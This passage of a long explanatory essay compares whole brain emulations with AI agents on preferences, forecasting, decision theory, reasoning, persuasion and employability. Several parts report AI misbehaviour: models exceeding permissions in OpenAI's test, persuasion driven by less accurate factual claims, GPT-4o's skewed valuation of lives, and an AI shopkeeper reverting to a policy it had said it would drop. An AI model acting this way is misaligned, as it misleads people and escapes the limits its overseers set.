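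Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent, even though its answers contradicted each other. They also found that GPT-4o discounts future money hyperbolically, as people tend to do, which can produce contradictions over time. A hyperbolic discounter values a payment due in n months at 1/(1 + kn) of the full amount. If k is 0.1, $1,500 in six months is worth 1,500/1.6 = $938 now, so the discounter would rather have $1,000 immediately. If both payments are two years further away, the smaller is worth 1,000/3.4 = $294 and the larger 1,500/4 = $375, so the discounter plans to wait for the larger one, but takes the $1,000 once the two years have passed.

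Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices proves little unless the preferences carry over to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a new treatment for a painful disease to a new library should also prefer a more effective treatment to the library. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed the test for a statement if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed.

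| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less coherent than the mid-sized one. The test is strict, since a single changed answer out of 20 can make an otherwise rising series fail. It can also be too lenient, because a model that never chooses any of the seven versions passes.

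In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge how much a particular person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $240 for another, they should be indifferent between the first flight and the second flight plus $60. The models' answers departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could reproduce them. Current models thus seem better at ranking outcomes than at judging the size of the differences between them.

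Nobody has given people exactly these tests, so it isn't clear whether an emulation would do better. An emulation of a typical Dutch participant should score about 0.88 for consistency on budget choices, a narrow test on which even an obsolete language model scored higher.

### Calibrated forecasts

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, the average of

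(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21. One who correctly says 55% on half the days and 5% on the rest is just as well calibrated but scores 0.15.

Some people are much better at forecasting than others. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the top performers in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. A faithful emulation of a superforecaster should forecast about as well as the original.

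Forecasting bots, which use language models to search for information and estimate probabilities, have recently almost caught up with expert forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of top bots. The scores below come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

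| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 is far too small to show that the Pros were better (p = 0.935), but four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. Teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

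In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hundreds of people and bots entered, but the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Every question had an answer within about four months, and the cup gives the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which presumably favours a bot that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

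ForecastBench, another comparison, pointed the same way in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. It adds that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, so the top systems might be copying the market. These objections are reasonable, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts.

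Bots' probabilities can be badly calibrated even when their research is good. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that a simple correction called Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one number and adds another. For example, if a bot's 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, multiplying the log odds by 0.63 and adding nothing turns 90% into 80%, and also turns 97% into 90%. A program could correct an emulation's forecasts in the same way if it had a long enough record of past forecasts.

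### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag by coin flip and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same number, so the odds are

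(7/3)⁸ / (7/3)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1,

or a probability of about 97%. Edwards found that people typically said between 70% and 80%.

In other situations people overreact to evidence. For example, when a test for a disease comes back positive, they may ignore how rare the disease is. An emulation would presumably underreact and overreact in the same situations as the person it was copied from.

Good Judgment claims that superforecasters are good at not overreacting to dramatic news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to the Federal Reserve's tightening. The firm's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market prices will overreact whenever the market does. A single episode chosen by the firm is weak evidence that its forecasters generally update better, but relying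 on market prices does carry this risk.

Language models can apply Bayes' rule correctly in a textbook problem and still fail to use it over a conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Linlu Qiu and colleagues, models recommended flights to a simulated traveller over several rounds and were given the traveller's preferred flight after each one. Most models improved little after the first round, although each choice revealed more about what the traveller wanted. Training the models to imitate a program that followed Bayes' rule made them better at this task and at others they had not trained on. Mentioning the rule in the prompt seems less useful. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that forecasting prompts labelled "Bayesian" did worse than others in two small experiments.

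### Consistent and still unsuccessful

An agent with coherent preferences can still fail because it is misinformed, as when a doctor misses a disease she has never heard of. It can also have bad goals. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices were consistent enough for them to estimate this exchange rate, but almost everybody would reject the values behind it. A more coherent agent with the same values would act on them more reliably.

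It's also uncertain whether such preferences affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, promising in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. In 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance, language-model judges preferred the work written for an outcome the model ranked highly. When the prompt urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, which suggests that the models could do better work but that their apparent preferences didn't lead them to do it.

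People often fail to do what they sincerely intend. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found in 2006 that American gym members on monthly contracts paid more than $17 a visit on average, though they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Many had probably expected to exercise more. An emulation of one of them might well have the same problem, for example by signing up for a language course and then ceasing to attend.

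Artificial agents can also return to a policy they have recognised as a mistake. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed out the problem, it announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. The shop lost money, though Anthropic later reported that newer models with better tools did considerably better.

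### Playing against a copy

To choose well, an agent has to predict the result of each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a crash, than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. If voters tend to choose a certain party when the economy is already weak, that party's victory is a sign of a bad year ahead, even if its policies do no harm.

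Philosophers disagree about whether an agent deciding what to do should consider what its own action would be a sign of. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action would bring about. Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the action that would be the best news, taking into account anything the action reveals about the rest of the world. The two theories lead to the same choice in most everyday decisions but can lead to different choices when an agent deals with its own copy.

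Suppose an owner starts two copies of an emulation from the same saved state, puts them in identical rooms where they can't communicate, and asks each to cooperate or defect. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

| First copy | Second copy | First copy receives | Second copy receives |
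|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | $300 | $300 |
| Cooperates | Defects | $0 | $400 |
| Defects | Cooperates | $400 | $0 |
| Defects | Defects | $100 | $100 |

Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the first copy's choice can't affect the second's, and the first gets $100 more by defecting whatever the second does. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the second copy will almost certainly make the same choice. The first copy should therefore expect about $300 if it cooperates and about $100 if it defects.

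Noise in the simulated neurons could make the copies choose differently. If each copy thinks the other will match its choice with probability q, whichever choice it makes, then its expected payoff is 300q given that it cooperates and 100q + 400(1 − q) given that it defects. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if q is above two-thirds. For two copies that had spent a year apart, q might well be lower than that.

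A copy that cares as much about the other's money as about its own has no dilemma. The pair gets $600 if both cooperate, $400 if only one does and $200 if neither does. Cooperating raises the total by $200 whatever the other copy does, so both theories recommend it. An emulation that shared Parfit's view of survival might care this much about a recent copy of itself.

### Not knowing which copy one is

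The best-known case in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either the second of two boxes or both. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes only the second box should expect $990,000, and an agent that takes both should expect $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the second box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they are.

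In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. No such predictor exists for people, but an emulation's owner could predict its choice by running a copy through the same situation first. If the emulation can't tell whether it is the first run or the second, it may give each possibility a probability of one half. In the first run, taking only the closed box causes the owner to put $1 million in it for the second run. In the second, taking only the closed box gives up $1,000. If the emulation cares about what the second run receives, taking only the closed box gains 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 on average, and even causal decision theory recommends it.

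Not knowing which copy one is can also make it hard to say how likely an event is. Suppose an owner flips a fair coin and starts one copy of an emulation on heads, or two copies in identical rooms on tails. Each copy knows the procedure and can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed tails. All payments and winnings go through a single account that the copies care about equally.

Some philosophers think each copy should put the chance of tails at one half, because the coin is fair and the copy always expected to wake up in such a room. Others say two-thirds, because if the owner repeated the procedure many times, two-thirds of the copies would wake after tails. The copy must also decide whether to consider only its own ticket, as causal decision theory suggests, or to assume that any other copy will make the same choice, as evidential decision theory suggests. The table shows how much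 a copy would expect to gain by buying a ticket at each of two prices.

| Chance of tails | Tickets considered | Ticket costs $60 | Ticket costs $75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Its own | −$10.00 | −$25.00 |
| 2/3 | Its own | +$6.67 | −$8.33 |
| 1/2 | Every copy's | +$10.00 | −$12.50 |
| 2/3 | Every copy's | +$33.33 | +$8.33 |
| Actual average change in the account | | +$10.00 | −$12.50 |

Copies that use a probability of one half and consider only their own ticket turn down a profitable bet at $60. Copies that use two-thirds and consider every ticket accept a losing bet at $75, because they count the second copy twice. The other two combinations lead to the right decision at both prices. The philosopher R. A. Briggs reached a similar conclusion in 2010 about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a person wakes once or twice without remembering any earlier waking. An emulation or artificial agent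 could have sensible views about probability and about decisions and still lose money because those views are incompatible.

### What people and language models choose

Human intuitions about such problems are mixed. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Tversky had students play prisoner's dilemmas against strangers. When students knew the other player had defected, 3% cooperated, and when they knew the other had cooperated, 16% did. But 37% cooperated when they didn't know, even though most would have defected in either case. In a version of Newcomb's problem with a computer program as the predictor, 65% took one box. Many people seem to act as if their choice could influence what somebody else has already done.

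An emulation would probably inherit this tendency, which loses money against a stranger but could leave both players with $300 instead of $100 when the other player is a fresh copy. Its intuition about when to rely on the tendency might be wrong, since no human has ever met an exact copy of themselves. It might treat a new copy as a rival, or trust an old one whose experiences had made it quite different. The emulation's owner could measure how often copies make the same choice by running many pairs from saved states, and the result would be a better guide than intuition.

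Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on Newcomb-like problems in 2024. Decision theorists agree on the answers to some of the questions, such as what evidential decision theory recommends in a given case. Other questions asked what the model itself would choose. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favor evidential decision theory more on the second, though views varied widely between models. Each model's views were fairly consistent across different kinds of question.

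This doesn't show that better reasoning leads to evidential decision theory. The more capable models may have learned more from the long online debate about Newcomb's problem, or their later training may have favoured cooperative answers. A model's stated view may also have little effect on what it does, as Zhou and Ackerman found with preferences.

The correlation between copies is easier to measure in a language model than in an emulation, because the copies already exist. Two copies that receive the same prompt and pick the most likely word at every step should nearly always make the same choice. But they may choose differently if one prompt calls the model "Player A" and the other "Player B", since Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the options could change a model's moral judgements. A model that cooperates on the assumption that its copy will do the same could then end up with nothing.

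## Kinds of reasoning each might do better

People find tying a shoelace easy and multiplying large numbers hard, although tying the lace takes far more computation. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to natural selection, which has had far longer to improve perception and movement than to improve abstract reasoning, which is probably less than 100,000 years old. A faithful emulation should find the same tasks easy and hard as its original does. An agent built from scratch may have different strengths because it has a different history.

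Korteling and colleagues expected AI systems to remain special-purpose devices for the foreseeable future. Hanson had been even more doubtful in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview he gave while writing *The Age of Em*. Veteran AI researchers had told him that their subfields had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. The results of 2026 contradict both forecasts for some kinds of reasoning but provide much less evidence about others.

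### Mathematics and formal proof

In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems meant to resist AI for a long time. The table shows the best scores since then. The first is from Epoch, the next two are from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the last is OpenAI's own figure, from *GPT-6 Astra*.

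| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |

Epoch had corrected many of the problems before the last test, so the scores are not strictly comparable. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Astra then solved the only problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning its scores can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

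Mathematics suits trained agents because a computer can check much of it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes each step in a formal language, and the program rejects any step that does not follow. A company can have a model attempt thousands of proofs, use Lean to discard the failures, and adjust the model's connections to make the successful steps more likely. An emulated mathematician could use Lean too, but would have to learn from its mistakes the way a person does.

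AI systems have also started to solve problems that mathematicians could not. In August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten open problems, including a new limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. The company estimated that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at its public prices, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An OpenAI researcher said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

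Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain why such announcements are weak evidence of general ability. Companies announce successes but seldom say how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. Part of a solution may also have already been in the literature. To avoid most of these weaknesses, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each, with no human help. Astra solved two of the questions (3%), and the other four solved none.

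Nobody had solved any of the 68, so that score isn't low by human standards. By the 2026 forum estimate of emulation costs, $300 would buy at most about two minutes of an emulated mathematician's thought.

The same model can do less well in other fields. Epoch combines many tests into a single scale of ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores a record 170 on the mathematical tests but 164 on the software engineering tests, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. This unevenness would do little to help an emulation compete for work, because an employer can use a different model for each task.

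### Searching through many possibilities

Computers search well because they can repeat a simple step very quickly without losing their place. A chess grandmaster probably considers no more than about a hundred positions before an ordinary move. When AlphaZero beat the conventional program Stockfish, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero could win with less search because its network had learned which positions were worth examining.

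An emulated grandmaster running at five times normal speed might consider 500 positions in the time the original took to consider 100. It would choose them well, as grandmasters do, but a program that also chooses well can consider far more in the same time.

In 2025 Google DeepMind applied this approach outside games with AlphaEvolve. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each result, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49.

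Search works only if the agent can recognise a good answer. AlphaEvolve could score matrix multiplication algorithms by counting the multiplications they used, but no program can score a million possible careers for a school-leaver. Even in a game, a search can go wrong if the agent misjudges the positions it reaches, as the Go program KataGo does when stones form a ring.

People can learn some of what a machine finds. Lisa Schut and colleagues demonstrated this in a study published in 2025. They looked inside AlphaZero for patterns of activity that separated the line of play it preferred from worse lines it had considered, and treated each pattern as a possible chess concept. They kept a concept only if it passed two tests:

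- Training a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept had to make it choose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions.
- The concept had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also chosen concepts that were easy to teach, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

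An emulated grandmaster could presumably learn the same concepts. Its owner could then copy it, so only one emulation would need to take the lessons.

### Keeping a lot of information in view

Human working memory holds only a few chunks of information. Several current language models accept a prompt of a million tokens, roughly the length of nine novels, and can use any part of it when generating the next word. A lawyer reading a contract of that length has to rely on notes and memory to notice that page 2,000 contradicts page 3, while a model can access both pages at once.

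Models don't always use the information available to them. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared few words with it. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden, so looking for matching words won't help. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well as they did with short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

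Those models are now old, and the newest may do much better. But the experiment shows that a model can accept more text than it can reason about at once. An emulated lawyer would understand the connection as soon as she saw both passages, but she might never look at them together. She could ask a language model to find passages that might be connected and then check them herself.

### New mental modules

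Sotala argues that a mind able to design new mental modules might eventually outperform people in any field, even without better hardware. A general problem has endless possible solutions, but a module built around regularities in one kind of problem can skip most of them. People seem to have such modules for tasks such as recognising faces and learning language, but there was no selection pressure to evolve one for computer code.

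Software has no shape, so programmers can't picture it the way builders can picture a house, and any diagram of it covers only a small part. The engineer Fred Brooks considered this one of the basic difficulties of programming. Yudkowsky's "codic cortex" would let a mind perceive code directly and recognise when two programs do the same job.

Sotala borrows Yudkowsky's example of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One program finds the 30th number by calling itself to find the 29th and the 28th, and so on down to the start. Another keeps the latest two numbers and repeatedly adds them. The two programs always give the same answer, but the first makes about 2.7 million calls and the second needs 29 additions. A useful sense for code would have to detect both the identical results and the enormous difference in work.

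The codic cortex could not be infallible, because a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. It would therefore have illusions, as human vision does.

Training on code might produce something like this sense without anyone designing it. In 2025 Anjiang Wei and colleagues tested 19 language models on pairs of programs, with half of the pairs equivalent. In the two hardest categories, the best accuracies were 63.8% and 76.2% (guessing would give 50%). The models often relied on how similar the two programs looked. These results predate the models of 2026, but they show that a model can learn to write a lot of code before it can reliably tell what code does.

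Sotala notes that improving a module that designs other modules would be especially valuable, since every later module would benefit. An artificial agent built with this in mind might be able to make such an improvement. An emulation would have the same trouble connecting a new module to its neurons as it would connecting a built-in calculator.

### Learning from few examples

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, because the model can also answer questions about tax law in eight languages, which no child can do. The word count also leaves out everything the child sees and touches. Still, people clearly learn to speak from far fewer words than language models do.

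Researchers have tried to narrow the gap. The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training data. On a test of grammar, the best entry that year roughly matched Llama 2, which had trained on two trillion tokens, but it did worse on tests of understanding. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a small network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one young child. Given a common word and four pictures, it picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

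Extra computation can partly replace data. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues reported getting as much from 200 million tokens as standard training would get from about five times as many. They trained several networks on the same text many times over, with strong penalties to stop them memorising it, and averaged the networks' predictions. Even if this gain carried over fully to the largest models, it would only shrink a 100,000-fold gap to about 20,000-fold.

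An emulation of an adult would start with everything its original knew, including how to speak. It would also keep the original's ability to learn from a few examples, if its builders had correctly copied the rules of synaptic change. Until recently, this ability looked like one of its surest advantages over artificial agents.

The advantage is less secure when a language model has finished training and only has to learn one new task. In March 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher for using fewer actions. People can solve all the games, while the best AI system that spring scored about 0.5%.

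In September ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, keeps a record of the game and passes on the model's moves. The 62.7% came from a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and the 99.9% came from one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view as the record grows.

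The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the higher one may better indicate what Astra can do with good support. The 37-point gap also shows how much a model's learning can depend on the software around it. A person can play the games without such software because the brain does this work.

According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra used fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level, presumably in the higher-scoring run. ARC Prize cautions that the same action always has the same effect in its closed game worlds, so success in them does not prove general intelligence. A workplace is less predictable, since a new employee has to learn from colleagues who change their minds. Still, an emulation could no longer count on learning an unfamiliar puzzle faster than an agent built from scratch.

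### Understanding and persuading people

An emulation could still predict people partly by consulting its own feelings, so one might expect it to persuade them better than an agent built from scratch would.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A faithful emulation of one of those debaters would probably also have been less persuasive than the AI systems.

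An earlier experiment suggests how a machine can persuade people without understanding them very well. Hackenburg's team had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A human debater can't recall statistics as quickly as a language model, and may be more reluctant to make them up.

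Persuading a stranger in one conversation is different from knowing a particular person well. The digital twins described earlier were poor at predicting how an individual would answer new questions. A woman who has been married for 30 years probably knows better than any such twin what would upset her husband. Her emulation would know this too, but it could share the knowledge with another person's emulation only by describing it.

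### Long projects with unclear goals

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that it was at least 16 hours.

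METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, few of which take people that long. A model that succeeds at nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Estimates also depend on the method, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Horizons are given in hours of a skilled person's work, so they do not measure how long the model itself can keep working.

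A half chance of success is too low for most jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing during each unit of a task, like a radioactive atom with a constant chance of decaying. An agent with a horizon of h hours would then complete a task of t hours with probability

0.5^(t/h).

If h is 16 hours, the agent would have a 3% chance of completing a two-week, 80-hour project. It would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. An agent that noticed and repaired its own mistakes would do better than this on long tasks.

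METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, which some work lacks. If a town council asks somebody to make its museum more welcoming, the worker has to find out what the council means, notice that the volunteers object, and perhaps explain after six months that the money should go to the library instead. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls it "fundamentally flawed" to use benchmarks to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Its main example is GDPval, a benchmark for which OpenAI had hundreds of experts write realistic tasks from their own work.

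Vague goals can also let an agent do things nobody wanted. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But this was the company's own test, and Live Science reports that OpenAI has since abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

The strongest case for an emulation having an advantage is on long, loosely defined projects. People run museums for decades, and they know many unwritten rules about what an employer would object to. But an emulation's performance over months would also be the hardest thing for its builders to get right. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 forum memo that contains the cost estimate, suggests that a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

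The memo also considers distillation, which means training a less computationally demanding network to imitate the emulation. Imitating the next few seconds of behaviour might be fairly easy. To learn how a person's beliefs develop over years, though, the network might need examples from emulations that had lived through those years. Producing these examples would be very expensive and might wrong the people emulated. A distilled copy of a museum director might answer a question convincingly but be unable to run the museum.

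### Whether anyone would employ an emulation

Hanson bases his case for emulated workers on the idea that a good enough copy could "do tasks as well as the original", as he told io9. An employer could scan the person best suited to a job, train the emulation once and make as many copies as the job required. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects such copies to displace humans in most jobs once they are cheap.

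The ability to be copied would give emulations an advantage over ordinary people, but not over artificial agents, which can also be copied. Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* argues that today's computers improve faster than brains partly because their hardware improves faster. Emulations would run on the same hardware as artificial agents, so the two would differ only in their software. The emulations' software would have the advantage of fitting existing languages, firms and laws, which people built around human minds.

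*Why Age of Em Will Happen* adds an argument from the history of technology. People still walk despite having cars, and still build with wood despite having steel. An old technology survives if the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies from use to use. Mental work is extremely varied, so Hanson expects emulations to remain competitive at many jobs for a long time. He thinks his book would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income.

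The 2026 memo argues the opposite, that emulations will probably arrive after artificial general intelligence and that purpose-built AI would by then do almost any mental task better and more cheaply. The brain evolved within the limits of its chemistry, and much of it does work unrelated to abstract thought. A faithful emulation would have to simulate all of this. The memo estimates that having an emulation write a 2,000-word document would cost about a million times as much as having a current language model write it.

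A small calculation shows where the two positions differ. Suppose the best AI is cheaper than an emulation by a factor of 10^a for equally good work on a given task, and that a is normally distributed across tasks with mean m and standard deviation s. Emulations are cheaper when a is below zero, which is true for a share Φ(−m/s) of all tasks. The table uses an invented value of 2 for s.

| Average advantage of AI | Share of tasks that emulations do more cheaply |
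|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper (m = 1) | 31% |
| 100 times cheaper (m = 2) | 16% |
| 10,000 times cheaper (m = 4) | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 times cheaper (m = 6) | 0.1% |

More efficient emulation would increase the emulations' share, but cheaper chips would not, because they would lower both costs equally. The memo mentions an estimate by Joe Carlsmith that the brain's mental work might need only about a thousandth of the computation that a detailed simulation does. If distillation achieved that saving, m would fall from 6 to 3, and the emulations' share would rise from 0.1% to about 7%.

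The memo's position looks stronger now. Hanson called it "pretty crazy" to expect one research team to invent a general intelligence through a few key insights, and no team has done quite that. But language models have become useful at a very wide range of tasks within a few years, much faster than his old estimate of centuries implied. He also argued that artificial software ages badly because it depends on separate modules, but he was describing programs written by people, and the argument applies less clearly to large trained networks. Neither side can test its forecast of what an emulation would cost.

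### Advice from a copy of a particular person

The memo leaves open one kind of work, which is work that needs a certain human being. It lists four things that might set an emulation apart from other AI:

- It is a specific person, with that person's identity and expertise.
- It has human values by construction.
- Its mental abilities have known limits.
- People might trust it for social or political reasons.

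The memo dismisses the last two. Designers could limit an artificial agent more easily than they could build an emulation, and living people with AI assistants could fill positions of trust. It takes the first two more seriously but doubts they would justify the cost.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation would be very helpful, because it could make itself more intelligent and then prevent a dangerous AI from killing everyone. It still opposes the research, arguing that a project that solved only part of the problem would probably speed up ordinary AI instead.

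Emulations could also inherit human cruelty, favouritism and love of power. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, warn that naively copying the brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths. Copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would not guarantee a good result, because a copy with different experiences might turn out differently. They prefer to identify useful features, such as the robustness of human vision, and build only those into AI. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations would keep roughly the human range of desires, "even when those desires are no longer functional".

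The memo also questions whether people should trust an emulation more than an artificial agent. A slightly inaccurate copy might behave like a person who is drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human has experienced. A kind and honest doctor might not stay that way after learning that she had a thousand copies and could outthink her former colleagues.

These objections are weaker when the question is about the person herself. Suppose the emulated trader's daughter wants to know whether her mother would have approved of selling the family home, not what a wise or typical person would advise. A language model that had read her mother's letters might guess well, but it would have to invent whatever the letters left out. A faithful emulation could draw on her mother's memories and affections, including any unfairness towards her brother.

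The daughter would find it harder to say what her mother would endorse on reflection, after learning more and hearing the best arguments on each side. The first argument a person hears can affect how she judges the second, so the daughter could start ten copies from the same saved state and present the arguments to each in a different order. If nine agreed, she would have a reasonable answer, but if they split evenly, her mother might have had no settled view.

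According to the memo, long reflection is the hardest human activity to emulate, speed up and check. A faulty learning rule might barely affect an afternoon's discussion of the house but could distort several years of thought about how to live, and the fault would be hard to detect after the original person had died. A woman who expects her children to need such advice could answer some of their questions while she is alive. This would cost nothing and give them something to check the emulation against.
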